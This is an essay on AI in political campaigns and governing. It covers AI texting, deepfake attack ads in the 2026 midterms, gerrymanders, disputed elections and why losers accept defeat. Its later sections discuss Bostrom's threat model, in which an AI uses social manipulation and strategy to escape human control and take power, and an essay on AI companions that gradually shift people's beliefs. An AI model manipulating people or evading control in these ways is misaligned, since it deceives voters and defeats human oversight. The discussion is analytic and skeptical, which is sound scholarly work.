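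One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centers, but decided that the technology would help voters feel heard. When a candidate has few volunteers, voters who don't talk with an AI may not get to talk with the campaign at all.

NPR reported some rare figures on exposure. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, said that about 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. By July, the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages. This is close to the response rate in Chen and colleagues' paid recruitment.

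If a campaign texted all 5 million voters in the earlier example and 1% had a conversation with a lasting effect of 3 points, its margin would grow by 0.06 points. This estimate could be too high if most of the people who reply are already firm supporters, or opponents who want to argue. But texting also collects information that a campaign could use to improve its other messages.

It is hard to tell how many campaigns used these tools, because the firms' clients often didn't want to say so publicly. Convos, another AI texting company, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that many by July. The Washington Post reported in September 2026 that candidates were also using commercial language models despite the providers' limits on campaign use.

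Some campaign technology companies refused to offer AI conversations. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that a chatbot might give false information, or that someone might trick it into making offensive statements in the candidate's voice. A widely shared screenshot of such a message could reach far more voters than the chatbot. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this disclosure would not make a conversation less persuasive once it begins, though it may affect who replies.

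### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million on advertisements made with AI in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the advertisements.

Most of the growth in AI advertising came late in the year. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports 33 advertisements in May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with almost $80 million spent. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the project had counted 220 advertisements by mid-October.

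Nearly all of this money paid for showing the advertisements, since AI makes them cheap to produce. Spending on political advertising of all kinds had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so less than 3% of it went to advertisements that researchers could identify as using AI.

The project found these advertisements by looking for disclaimers, news reports and images that seemed artificial. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos had no disclaimer. At least 29 states banned or restricted AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but no federal rule required a disclaimer.

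The Wesleyan Media Project warns that its count is too low, because AI can contribute to an advertisement invisibly. A campaign that uses a language model to write and test scripts, then films real people, would not be counted. The undercount may also exaggerate the difference between the parties. The 90% figure shows that Republicans ran most of the recognizably artificial advertisements, but Democrats may have used AI more in other ways.

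Many of the best-known examples show an artificial version of an opponent on screen. In Ohio's Senate race, a Republican group showed a realistic imitation of the Democrat Sherrod Brown as a birthday guest who refuses to go home. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) uses this example to illustrate how quickly and cheaply campaigns can now make lifelike attacks.

In the Texas Senate race, the National Republican Senatorial Committee made a video in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, read his old posts aloud. Talarico had written the posts but never recorded the readings, according to PolitiFact (2026). Such a video can mislead viewers about how a candidate speaks and behaves even if the candidate wrote every word.

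### Republican losses and the effect of AI

Republicans then suffered losses "up and down the ballot," according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often, won in Texas. These results alone cannot establish the headline's claim that the advertisements didn't sway voters.

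Suppose the national mood moved the margin in an otherwise tied state 4 points against Republicans, and their AI advertisements moved it 0.3 points back. Republicans would lose by 3.7 points, and the advertisements would look like a failure. If the advertisements had instead moved the margin another 0.3 points against them, they would have lost by 4.3. An observer who sees only the final count cannot tell whether the advertisements helped or hurt. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republicans had reason to expect a difficult year even without AI.

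The choice of targets creates another problem. Groups may have made so many videos of Talarico because they considered him a serious threat. Candidates who attract AI attacks would then do better than average even if every attack lost them votes, just as patients who see many doctors tend to be sicker than other people.

Other spending also differed between races. The Wesleyan Media Project found that in the second half of October, 93% of advertising money in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's favored the Democrats, compared with only about a third in Texas. Talarico won despite his side's smaller share of late spending, but his win doesn't show that ordinary advertising is useless either.

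The same problems would have prevented anyone from crediting AI if Republicans had won. To learn what AI added, a researcher would have to compare an AI advertisement with the conventional one the campaign would otherwise have shown. At the earlier estimate of $200 per vote in a Senate race, $187 million of ordinary television advertising would gain about 935,000 votes. If AI made the advertisements 10% more effective, it would add about 94,000 votes across the country, far too few to notice in the national results, though they could decide a very close race.

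### A field experiment on AI texting

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes among people who have to see the message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out. Texting would let campaigns run field experiments instead, because a computer already controls each conversation. An experiment on turnout could work like this:

1. The campaign texts its supporters as usual.
2. When someone replies, the computer randomly assigns either an AI that encourages them to vote and helps them make a plan, or one that only asks about their opinions.
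3. After the election, researchers look up who in each group voted.

An experiment needs far fewer people if researchers wait for a reply before assigning people to groups. By the earlier formula, detecting a two-point increase in turnout among people who reply requires about 9,800 people per group, so Vector Political's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations would have been enough. If the researchers instead randomized the whole list and only 1% of recipients had a conversation, the average effect would shrink to 0.02 points, and they would need about 98 million people per group.

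An experiment on persuasion would also need a survey some weeks later, ideally by a separate company.

Comparing AI with a volunteer would be harder, because the difference between their effects is probably smaller than either effect. Detecting a half-point difference in turnout would take about 157,000 conversations of each kind. Using records of who voted in earlier elections could reduce that number, but a single campaign would still have trouble finding enough volunteers. Several campaigns could combine their results if they were willing to share them.

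## Disputed elections and the open-ended work of governing

The rule for winning an election works only if people apply it. Legislators or commissions draw the districts, officials decide who may run, poll workers count the ballots, and boards or courts certify the totals. The losers then have to let the winner take office. Someone at any of these steps can change who governs without changing any voter's mind.

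### District boundaries in the 2026 midterms

American states usually redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025, Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw theirs early, which would give the party a chance at five more seats in the midterms. Newsday's *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026) reports that Republicans redrew maps in eight states, although courts blocked the one in Missouri. They hoped to gain up to four seats in Florida, two in Ohio and one each in four other states. California's Democrats responded with their own map, which voters approved. In April 2026, the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts with Black majorities, which encouraged more redrawing in the South.

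A map drawn to favor one party is called a gerrymander. To win more seats with the same votes, the party has to spread its supporters over more districts, which makes its seats less safe. Suppose a party has 55% of the vote in a state with ten equal districts. The old map gives it 65% in six districts and 40% in the other four. The new map gives it 57% in nine districts and 37% in the tenth.

| Change in the party's vote share | Seats under the old map | Seats under the new map |
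|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 |
| −5 points | 6 | 9 |
| −8 points | 6 | 0 |

Real districts vary more than this, so a real party would lose its seats more gradually. The Republican maps also seemed to leave plenty of room for a bad year, since Trump would have taken more than 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the redrawn districts that Republicans hoped to win. But mapmakers know only how each neighborhood voted last time, and many voters had since turned against Trump. Republicans lost all nine races in redrawn districts that forecasters rated as toss-ups or as leaning Democratic, according to *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026). One Texas Republican lost a district that was as favorable to Trump as her old one, but where about three in five adults were new to her.

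Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. A Democratic redistricting group said Republicans had made no net gains in the states where they targeted Democratic seats (News From The States, *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*, 2026). However, Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Both can be true because the Democratic group compared the results with the seats Republicans held before, while Rakich compared them with what would have happened under the old maps in the same bad year for Republicans. Only Rakich's comparison measures the effect of redistricting, although it has to assume that people would have voted the same way in different districts.

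### Eligibility and counting in Venezuela

In Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, the candidate with the most votes was supposed to win. *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), by the Carter Center, an American organization that monitors elections, describes how the authorities first limited who could run. María Corina Machado had won the opposition's primary with more than 90% of the vote, but the electoral council did not let her register. It then failed to register the opposition's second choice, blaming a technical problem. The third choice, Edmundo González, got on the ballot.

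The voting machines themselves were reliable. Each one printed a paper receipt for every vote and, when voting ended, a results form that party representatives could sign and take away. Shortly after midnight, the council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won by 51.2% to 44.2%. It said a cyberattack had stopped it from publishing results for each polling station, but it gave no evidence and canceled three audits that could have checked the claim.

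The opposition collected and published the forms from 81.7% of polling stations, which gave González 67.1% and Maduro 30.4%. Even if every voter at the missing stations had chosen Maduro, González would still have won by about 55% to 43%, assuming those stations were of average size.

The government said the forms were forgeries. The Carter Center examined them and found the required security features, as did a United Nations panel that checked a small sample, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *UN and Carter Center condemn lack of transparency*. The country's highest court confirmed Maduro's victory after a review closed to independent observers, and he began a new term in January 2025. The opposition had met the win condition and could show it, but Maduro's allies controlled the electoral council, the courts and the army.

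### Romania's annulled election

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole presidential election, although nobody had shown that the count was wrong. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had come first on 24 November with nearly 23% of the vote, and the court had confirmed the result on 2 December after ordering a recount. On 4 December, the president published intelligence files on the campaign. Almost 48,000 Romanians had already voted in the runoff when the court annulled the election, according to *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next*.

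One of the files described 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in support of Georgescu two weeks before the vote. The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI to manipulate voters. In September 2025, prosecutors described a much larger, Russia-linked operation that had used more than 2,000 Facebook pages, AI-generated content and imitations of news sites.

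This is evidence of exposure, but a court also needs evidence of effects. The Venice Commission is an advisory body of the Council of Europe. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) says that judges should cancel an election only as a last resort, when irregularities may have changed the outcome. The report doesn't judge the Romanian decision, but it mentions an easier case. In 2016, Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff because officials had mishandled postal votes. The court could compare the number of affected ballots, about 78,000, with the winner's lead of about 31,000.

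Nobody can count the votes that a TikTok campaign moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. If his extra voters would otherwise have stayed at home, the operation would have had to win him about one in six of his votes to get him into the runoff. American experiments with online advertising usually find much smaller effects, but they mostly concern famous candidates, and messages about unfamiliar ones work better. Elena Lasconi took second place by only about 2,700 votes, so even a tiny effect could have changed who faced Georgescu.

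The court did not attempt any such estimate, as Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* (2026) points out. In a poll soon after the annulment, 62% of Romanians called it a bad decision. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan won. In a January 2026 poll, 36% of Romanians said they trusted Georgescu, more than any other politician, while 31% said they trusted Dan.

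The dispute was still going on two years after the vote. In March 2026, an appeal court excluded much of the evidence in a criminal case against Georgescu because investigators had obtained it unlawfully, according to Brussels Signal's *Romanian court says evidence against Georgescu ‘obtained unlawfully’* (2026). In November, the far-right party AUR published a report of more than 400 pages attacking the annulment, which Rachieru (2026) summarizes in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*. Dan replied that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment, as Nitu (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*. The ruling supports him, since it never explicitly mentions foreign interference. But Dan had repeatedly postponed the full explanation of the annulment that he had promised.

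### Certification in the United States

Certification, the step in which officials declare a count final, attracted little attention in the United States before 2020. Joe Biden won that year's presidential election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Donald Trump refused to concede, and his side filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost almost all of them. He asked Georgia's top election official to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's lead in the state, where a hand count had already confirmed Biden's win. In Michigan, the result had to be certified by a board of two Republicans and two Democrats, which approved it because one of the Republicans voted yes.

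On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from counting the electoral votes. Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count, refused Trump's demand that he reject some of the votes. Even after the attack, 147 Republican members of Congress voted against accepting the results from at least one state. Biden took office because enough Republican officials applied the rules against their own party's interest. In 2022, Congress made the rules harder to evade by raising the support needed for an objection from one member of each chamber to a fifth of each, and by stating in law that the vice president's role is ceremonial.

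The 2026 midterms brought similar claims and less disruption. Trump seemed to accept the result on election night, then shared posts questioning Democratic vote totals (Mollman 2026, *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results*). Six days after the vote, he asked whether anybody really believed the election had been honest, and blamed voting machines without explaining how they had affected it (Schneid 2026, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*). By early December, courts and auditors had found no irregularities, according to the fact-checking site Crosscheck (2026, *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors*).

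In six Colorado counties, Republican members of the boards that check election results refused to sign the midterm results. Robinson (2026), in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, explains that the refusals did not prevent certification because a board needs only a majority of signatures, so one member can't block it. The state certified its results on 27 November.

Colorado also checks its machines with a risk-limiting audit, in which teams from both parties compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records. If officials want at most a 5% chance of confirming the wrong winner and every ballot they check matches, they need to check roughly 6 divided by the margin, or about 60 ballots for a margin of 10% and 600 for a margin of 1%. Boulder County's Republicans objected that the audit had covered only races with wide margins and that the board could not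 check signatures or software security, which this kind of audit does leave to other safeguards. But a Boulder Republican who had refused to certify earlier results said he was not claiming any evidence of wrongdoing.

Each chamber of Congress judges the elections of its own members, so Congress can have the final say on a congressional race. That power is most dangerous when the result is close. Robinson gives the House result as 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans, so Republicans would have had to overturn at least 42 Democratic victories to take away the majority.

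### Why losers accept defeat

Przeworski's remark that democracy is a system in which parties lose elections raises the question of why a party with supporters in the army or the courts would ever give up power. His answer is that accepting defeat can be the party's best choice, even if it cares only about its own interests. In a simplified version of his argument, the loser compares two values:

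accepting = *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

resisting = *q* × *W* + (1 − *q*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance of winning the next election, *q* is the chance that resistance succeeds, and *W* is the value of holding office. *L* is the value of staying in opposition, and *F* is the value of a failed attempt to seize power.

Let *W* be 100, *L* 20 and *F* −50. With a 40% chance of winning next time and a 30% chance of successful resistance, accepting is worth 52 and resisting −5, so the party gives up power. If the party instead expects the winner to rig the next election and imprison the party's leaders, *p* might fall to 5% and *L* to −40. Accepting is then worth −33, while resisting is still worth −5, so the party does better to resist.

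A party is therefore more likely to accept defeat when it has a realistic chance of returning to power and when losing would not harm it too badly. Gerrymanders and bans on candidates reduce *p*, so they can do damage beyond the seats they decide. Acceptance has been far from automatic. By Przeworski's count, power changed hands through 544 elections and 577 coups between 1788 and 2008.

The formula concerns party leaders, but the political scientists Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug studied voters in *Losers' Consent* (2005), using surveys from many countries. People who had voted for the losing side were less satisfied with democracy, trusted government less and were more likely to think the election unfair. The gap was wider in new democracies and among people whose party kept losing. Anderson and Christine Guillory had earlier compared 11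 European democracies and found a smaller gap in countries that shared power more widely, where losing an election had less serious consequences.

These are correlations, and people who already distrust the system may be drawn to parties that lose. The evidence that leaders influence their supporters' acceptance of results is better. In a survey experiment published in 2021, Katherine Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned some Americans to read Trump's attacks on the electoral process. The attacks reduced confidence in elections among people who approved of him. They did not increase support for political violence.

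### Votes, office and policy

After a victory, a party no longer has one overriding goal. In *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties* (1990), the political scientist Kaare Strøm argued that parties want votes, office and policy, and often have to give up some of one to get more of another. A small party that joins a coalition gains ministries but may have to support policies its voters dislike. If it stays out, it can keep its voters and still bargain over individual laws.

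Strøm's research on minority governments supports this view. About a third of the postwar governments he studied in parliamentary democracies were minority governments. If parties wanted only office, those outside the cabinet would usually have combined to bring these governments down. Minority governments were more common where the opposition had real influence over laws, for example through strong parliamentary committees, and so had less need to be in the cabinet.

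Romania provided an example in 2026. Its budget deficit was 9.3% of GDP in 2024, the largest in the European Union, and 7.9% in 2025. Prime Minister Ilie Bolojan's government had raised taxes and cut spending to reduce it. In May 2026, the Social Democrats, whose voters these measures hurt, joined AUR in voting the government out. Green European Journal describes this as partly an attempt to avoid losing votes by governing. No count can determine whether either side won. The Social Democrats gave up influence over the budget and a share of power in the hope of keeping votes, and Dan had to look for a new majority a year after his own victory.

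### What an election says about policy

Winners often claim that voters have given them a mandate, meaning an instruction to carry out their program. Robert Dahl rejected this claim in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990). He argued that a ballot records a choice between candidates but doesn't show which of a candidate's policies the voter wanted. A party can even win when, on every issue, most voters disagree with it. In the next table, each group of voters chooses the party it agrees with on most issues.

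| Share of voters | Taxes | Health | Defense | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| 20% | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
| 20% | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| 40% | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |

Party A wins with 60% of the vote, but 60% of voters prefer Party B's position on each of the three issues.

Dahl's targets included Ronald Reagan, whose supporters claimed a mandate for conservative policies after he won 51% of the vote in 1980. In that year's exit poll, 38% of Reagan's voters said they had chosen him because it was time for a change, and only 11% because he was a real conservative.

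A government can learn much more about which policies people want from opinion polls than from the vote, as Dahl acknowledged. A claimed mandate can be useful even if it has little basis. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson found that after the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, members of Congress shifted their votes in the direction that voters seemed to demand. The shift lasted only months, until members decided that the public had changed less than they had thought.

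### How opinion turns against governments

A government that does what voters asked for can still lose their support. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public's demand for policy to a device that turns off the heating when a room is warm enough:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose the average voter wants defense spending of 110 and the country spends 100. Voters want more, so they elect a party that promises it. If the new government raises spending to 120, the same voters will want less, although their preferred level has not changed.

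Wlezien tested this with yearly surveys that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much or too little in various areas. When budgets for defense or social programs rose, public support for further increases fell. In 1980, for example, a majority of Americans said the country spent too little on defense. After several years of Reagan's military buildup, only a small minority did. The thermostat works only if people have some idea of what the government is doing, so the pattern is strongest on prominent issues.

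Governments also tend to lose votes the longer they rule. *The Cost of Ruling* (Nannestad and Paldam, 2002) found that the average government in an established democracy loses about 2.25 percentage points of the vote at the next election. In a two-party race, this moves the margin by 4.5 points. By the earlier formula, with σ = 4, that would reduce a government's chance of winning from 50% to 13%. Few campaign methods have effects close to that size.

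Researchers disagree about why governing parties lose support. Wlezien has argued that policy drifts further from what the public wants the longer one party governs. Another explanation is that every decision disappoints someone. If a government permanently loses 1% of its remaining supporters with each of ten decisions, it loses almost 10% of them in total, even if a large majority of its voters liked each decision. Some of the loss may also be unrelated to governing, because parties tend to take office after an unusually good result and then fall back toward their normal level.

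### Obama's campaign organization in government

Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign shows how far campaign skills carry over into government. It ended with about 13 million email addresses and a large network of volunteers. In January 2009, it became Organizing for America, a part of the Democratic National Committee, and began working to pass the president's program, especially his health insurance reform.

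The organization could still ask supporters to make calls, give money and hold events. But the reform now depended on a few undecided members of Congress, many of them Democrats from conservative areas where Obama had fewer supporters to mobilize. Party leaders won their votes by negotiating the text for months. The law passed the House by 219 to 212 in March 2010, and Democrats lost 63 House seats that November. Nobody ran an experiment that could show how many legislators the organization influenced.

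After Obama's reelection in 2012, his campaign became a nonprofit, Organizing for Action. One of its first goals was to require background checks for more gun sales, which about 90% of Americans supported in polls. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for the proposal, six fewer than it needed. An organization built to find and mobilize supporters could do little when most of the public already agreed and a minority of senators could block the bill.

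The same skills were more useful for signing people up for health insurance, where a deadline and a count made it clear what success meant. Enroll America, a nonprofit that employed many former Obama campaign workers, used statistical models to find people likely to be uninsured, much as the campaign had found likely supporters. The government's website enrolled only six people on its first day in October 2013. Mikey Dickerson, an engineer who had worked on the 2012 campaign, helped lead the repairs. By April 2014, about 8 million people had chosen a plan, compared with an original forecast of 7 million, though subsidies and the penalty for being uninsured probably account for much of the enrollment.

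### Measurable goals and the next election

Enrollment is one of many government goals that officials can measure, and sometimes they get better feedback than any campaign does. Most tests of campaign messages don't measure the outcome that matters, but an experiment on health insurance did. Around the end of Obama's presidency, the tax agency identified 4.5 million households that had paid the penalty for being uninsured and sent letters about how to get coverage to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin (2021) used official records to show that the letters increased coverage and reduced deaths among middle-aged people by about one for every 1,650 who got a letter.

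But a government has to choose its own measures, and it can improve a number without solving the problem. In the early 2000s, the British government told English hospitals to treat or admit emergency patients within four hours. The share who waited longer fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in early 2004. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how some hospitals improved their figures by leaving patients in ambulances outside, because the four hours were counted only from when they came in. Waiting times did improve, but the statistics overstated the improvement.

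Measurement also can't settle which goals matter most. The size of Romania's deficit was public, but the parties still disagreed about how fast to reduce it and who should pay.

The next election gives a government an overall score, and fear of a bad one is a strong reason to govern well. But this feedback is as late and as hard to interpret for a government as for a campaign, because it combines the effects of years of decisions with those of the economy, foreign events and the support that governing parties tend to lose over time. The Republican losses of 2026, for example, followed a war with Iran, economic discontent and a fall in Trump's popularity.

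Voters can also reward the wrong policies. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. A government that cared only about the next election would still spend on relief instead of preparation.

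## Whether an AI advantage would appear first where victory is clearly defined

An election produces a winner, while governing has no agreed score. This difference suggests an argument about where AI will gain an advantage first:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where someone can check whether it succeeded.
2. Officials can check who won an election. Nobody can check in the same way whether a government has succeeded.
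3. AI should therefore gain an advantage in elections before it gains one in governing.

The evidence for the first step is good, and the second is true wherever people apply the rules. But the third doesn't follow, because AI usually masters a task by making many attempts and checking each one, while a campaign is a single attempt that lasts for months.

### Mathematics and other checkable tasks

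Mathematics is the best example of the first step. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the news unsettled many people in the AI industry. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that a few months earlier, an OpenAI system had produced new results with proofs that others could check independently. When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every line, so developers can have a model try a theorem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass.

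AI does worse at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities by how long people take to do the tasks AI can complete. In METR's original results, that time doubled every four months. In the update, some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

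Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own evaluation, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in data from AI companies. Benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI could complete with 80% success were 33 times the length it handled in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times the length at Google.

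These comparisons don't prove that checking causes the difference, since developers have also worked hard on mathematics and coding. But checking probably matters, because reinforcement learning needs a score.

A task can take many steps and still suit AI. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay on AI strategy objected that mathematicians also follow long-range plans, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture. Suppose a task has fifty steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of failure. If a program can check only the final result, it will need about 194 attempts at the whole task, on average, to succeed once. If it can check each step and repeat the failures, it will need an average of about 56 tries at individual steps. Mathematicians can check parts of a proof separately, but a campaign can't check whether a speech in March brought it closer to winning in November.

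### How little one election result teaches

Suppose a party tests whether an AI system manages campaigns better than people do by randomly assigning the system or a person to manage each of a large number of tied races. If the system adds half a point to the margin, it raises the win probability from 50% to 55%, with σ = 4 as before. By the formula for planning advertising tests, the party would need about 1,570 races in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in wins. Comparing margins instead of wins would still take about 1,000 races per group.

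The U.S. House of Representatives has 435 districts, and most of their races aren't close. Anyone can check who won each race, but the results are far too few to train an AI system the way proof checkers can.

But some of the many smaller tasks in a campaign provide much better feedback. The next table compares five kinds of work on the four properties that helped programs master chess.

| Kind of work | Clear goal | Frequent feedback | Ability to simulate | Control over the outcome |
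|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes. The checker accepts or rejects. | Seconds to hours | Exact | High. Nobody opposes the attempt. |
| Fundraising emails | Mostly. Money counts, but so do unsubscribes. | Hours | Rough, but small tests on real donors are cheap. | Moderate. Donors decide. |
| Advertising tests | Yes, but the score is a survey answer. | Days | Rough | Moderate. The campaign controls what participants see. |
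| Whole elections | Yes. The counting rule picks the winner. | Once every few years | Rough | Low. Voters and rivals decide. |
| Governing | No agreed score | Fast for some measures, years for most results | Rough | Mixed. A government can spend money and give orders, but can't control the economy. |

Based on this comparison, AI should gain an advantage first in proofs, then in fundraising and writing persuasive messages, later in winning whole elections, and last in governing as a whole. The order of fundraising and persuasion is less certain, because companies can pay people to take part in millions of conversations and measure their opinions afterward.

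An AI advantage would appear much earlier in some government work than in elections. The IRS, for example, could see from official records who got health insurance after it sent them letters. No campaign has such good data on how people vote. An AI system could therefore become very good at getting people to enroll in a program before it could reliably win elections. How often someone can measure the result seems to matter more than whether the work is campaigning or governing.

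The evidence so far fits this order. AI has proved major theorems and raised more money than professional canvassers. It has also changed opinions more than elite debaters did, because it wrote more in the time available. No experiment has shown that a campaign using AI wins more votes than a good campaign without it. But the tasks near the top of the table are also easier to study, so the evidence would probably have appeared in this order even if AI were equally good at everything.

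### Doubts about long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage to be in what they call short-term work, which people can judge on its own merits as soon as it is finished. Their examples include software and bridge designs. Long-term work, such as leading a company or a country, requires a strategy that nobody can confidently judge until someone has carried it out. By this definition, writing an advertisement is short-term work, and planning a party's path to power over several years is long-term.

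They argue that greater intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer, because the world becomes too unpredictable. Advanced weather models predict the next few days much better than simple ones, but far enough ahead, no model does better than the seasonal average. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the fully AI firm to have little advantage, if any. The equivalent in politics would be a human campaign manager with AI tools competing against an AI manager.

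As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

This is weak evidence about AI. Voters choose politicians for many other qualities, and people with the highest scores may prefer other careers. The figures also don't show whether members of parliament with higher scores achieved more than their colleagues. Even if they did, the differences among people could be tiny compared with the difference between people and a future AI system.

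For years, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) dates the end of this advantage to around 2013 and sees no reason why people working with language models should keep theirs for longer. But chess programs could play millions of complete games. An AI campaign manager would have far fewer examples to learn from, so human judgment about voters should stay useful for longer.

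Another of Barak and Edelman's readers pointed out that AI would need to find only one kind of long-range plan at which it greatly outperformed people. Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to think such a plan is less likely, but it can't rule one out. The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect modest gains from planning ten moves ahead in a campaign, because an economic shock or a scandal can ruin the plan after three.

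### Social manipulation as a source of power

Bostrom took persuasion seriously as a source of power. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, lists six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world. Social manipulation would help it win support, get people to serve its goals, and escape human control. Strategizing would help it achieve long-term goals and overcome opposition. The others are improving its own intelligence, hacking, researching new technology, and making money.

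Bostrom calls an AI's persuasive ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. A chatbot that moves opinions a few points more than a champion debater falls far short of that. A persuasive system would also have to compete with persuasion by everyone else, including other AI systems.

Four of the six abilities involve many tasks with fast and fairly clear feedback. A hacking program either gets into a computer or doesn't, and a trading program makes or loses money. Social manipulation and strategizing offer much less feedback of this kind. If feedback determines which abilities AI gains first, AI would probably become dangerous in other ways before it could dominate politics by persuasion alone.

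The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom compared a superintelligent machine's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis suggested it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since an elephant has a far larger brain but doesn't rule over mice. Barak and Edelman are similarly skeptical about social manipulation. They note that it isn't easy to talk a dog out of a bone or a small child out of a toy, even for someone much more intelligent.

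Comparing voters to dogs understates what AI can do, because voters can follow an argument. The experiments with debaters and canvassers show that AI can persuade people better by text. But they don't show that it does so through deeper insight into people, so the skeptics may still be right that intelligence itself adds little.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues more specifically that an AI advantage could appear in persuasion before strategy. A conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a developer can collect a lot of feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their model to predict persuasive replies.

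The essay acknowledges that asking people for their opinion right after a conversation gives a poor training signal, since their answers may not reflect what they believe or will do. It suggests surveying them again later. Training a system on opinions measured several days after the conversation would still be much easier than training it to carry out plans that take years.

The essay also describes how a small effect could last. An AI companion or assistant wouldn't need to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if the person kept coming back before the effect wore off. This gives companies whose assistants people use every day a large advantage over a campaign that sends a few messages. But the essay estimates only a 30% chance that someone could build such an influential companion at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategy, and the same chance for an assistant.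 It gives a 15% chance for a system that about half of people would trust above other sources after talking to it. The author calls these numbers "very made-up," so they should be treated as highly uncertain.

### Predictions about political forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

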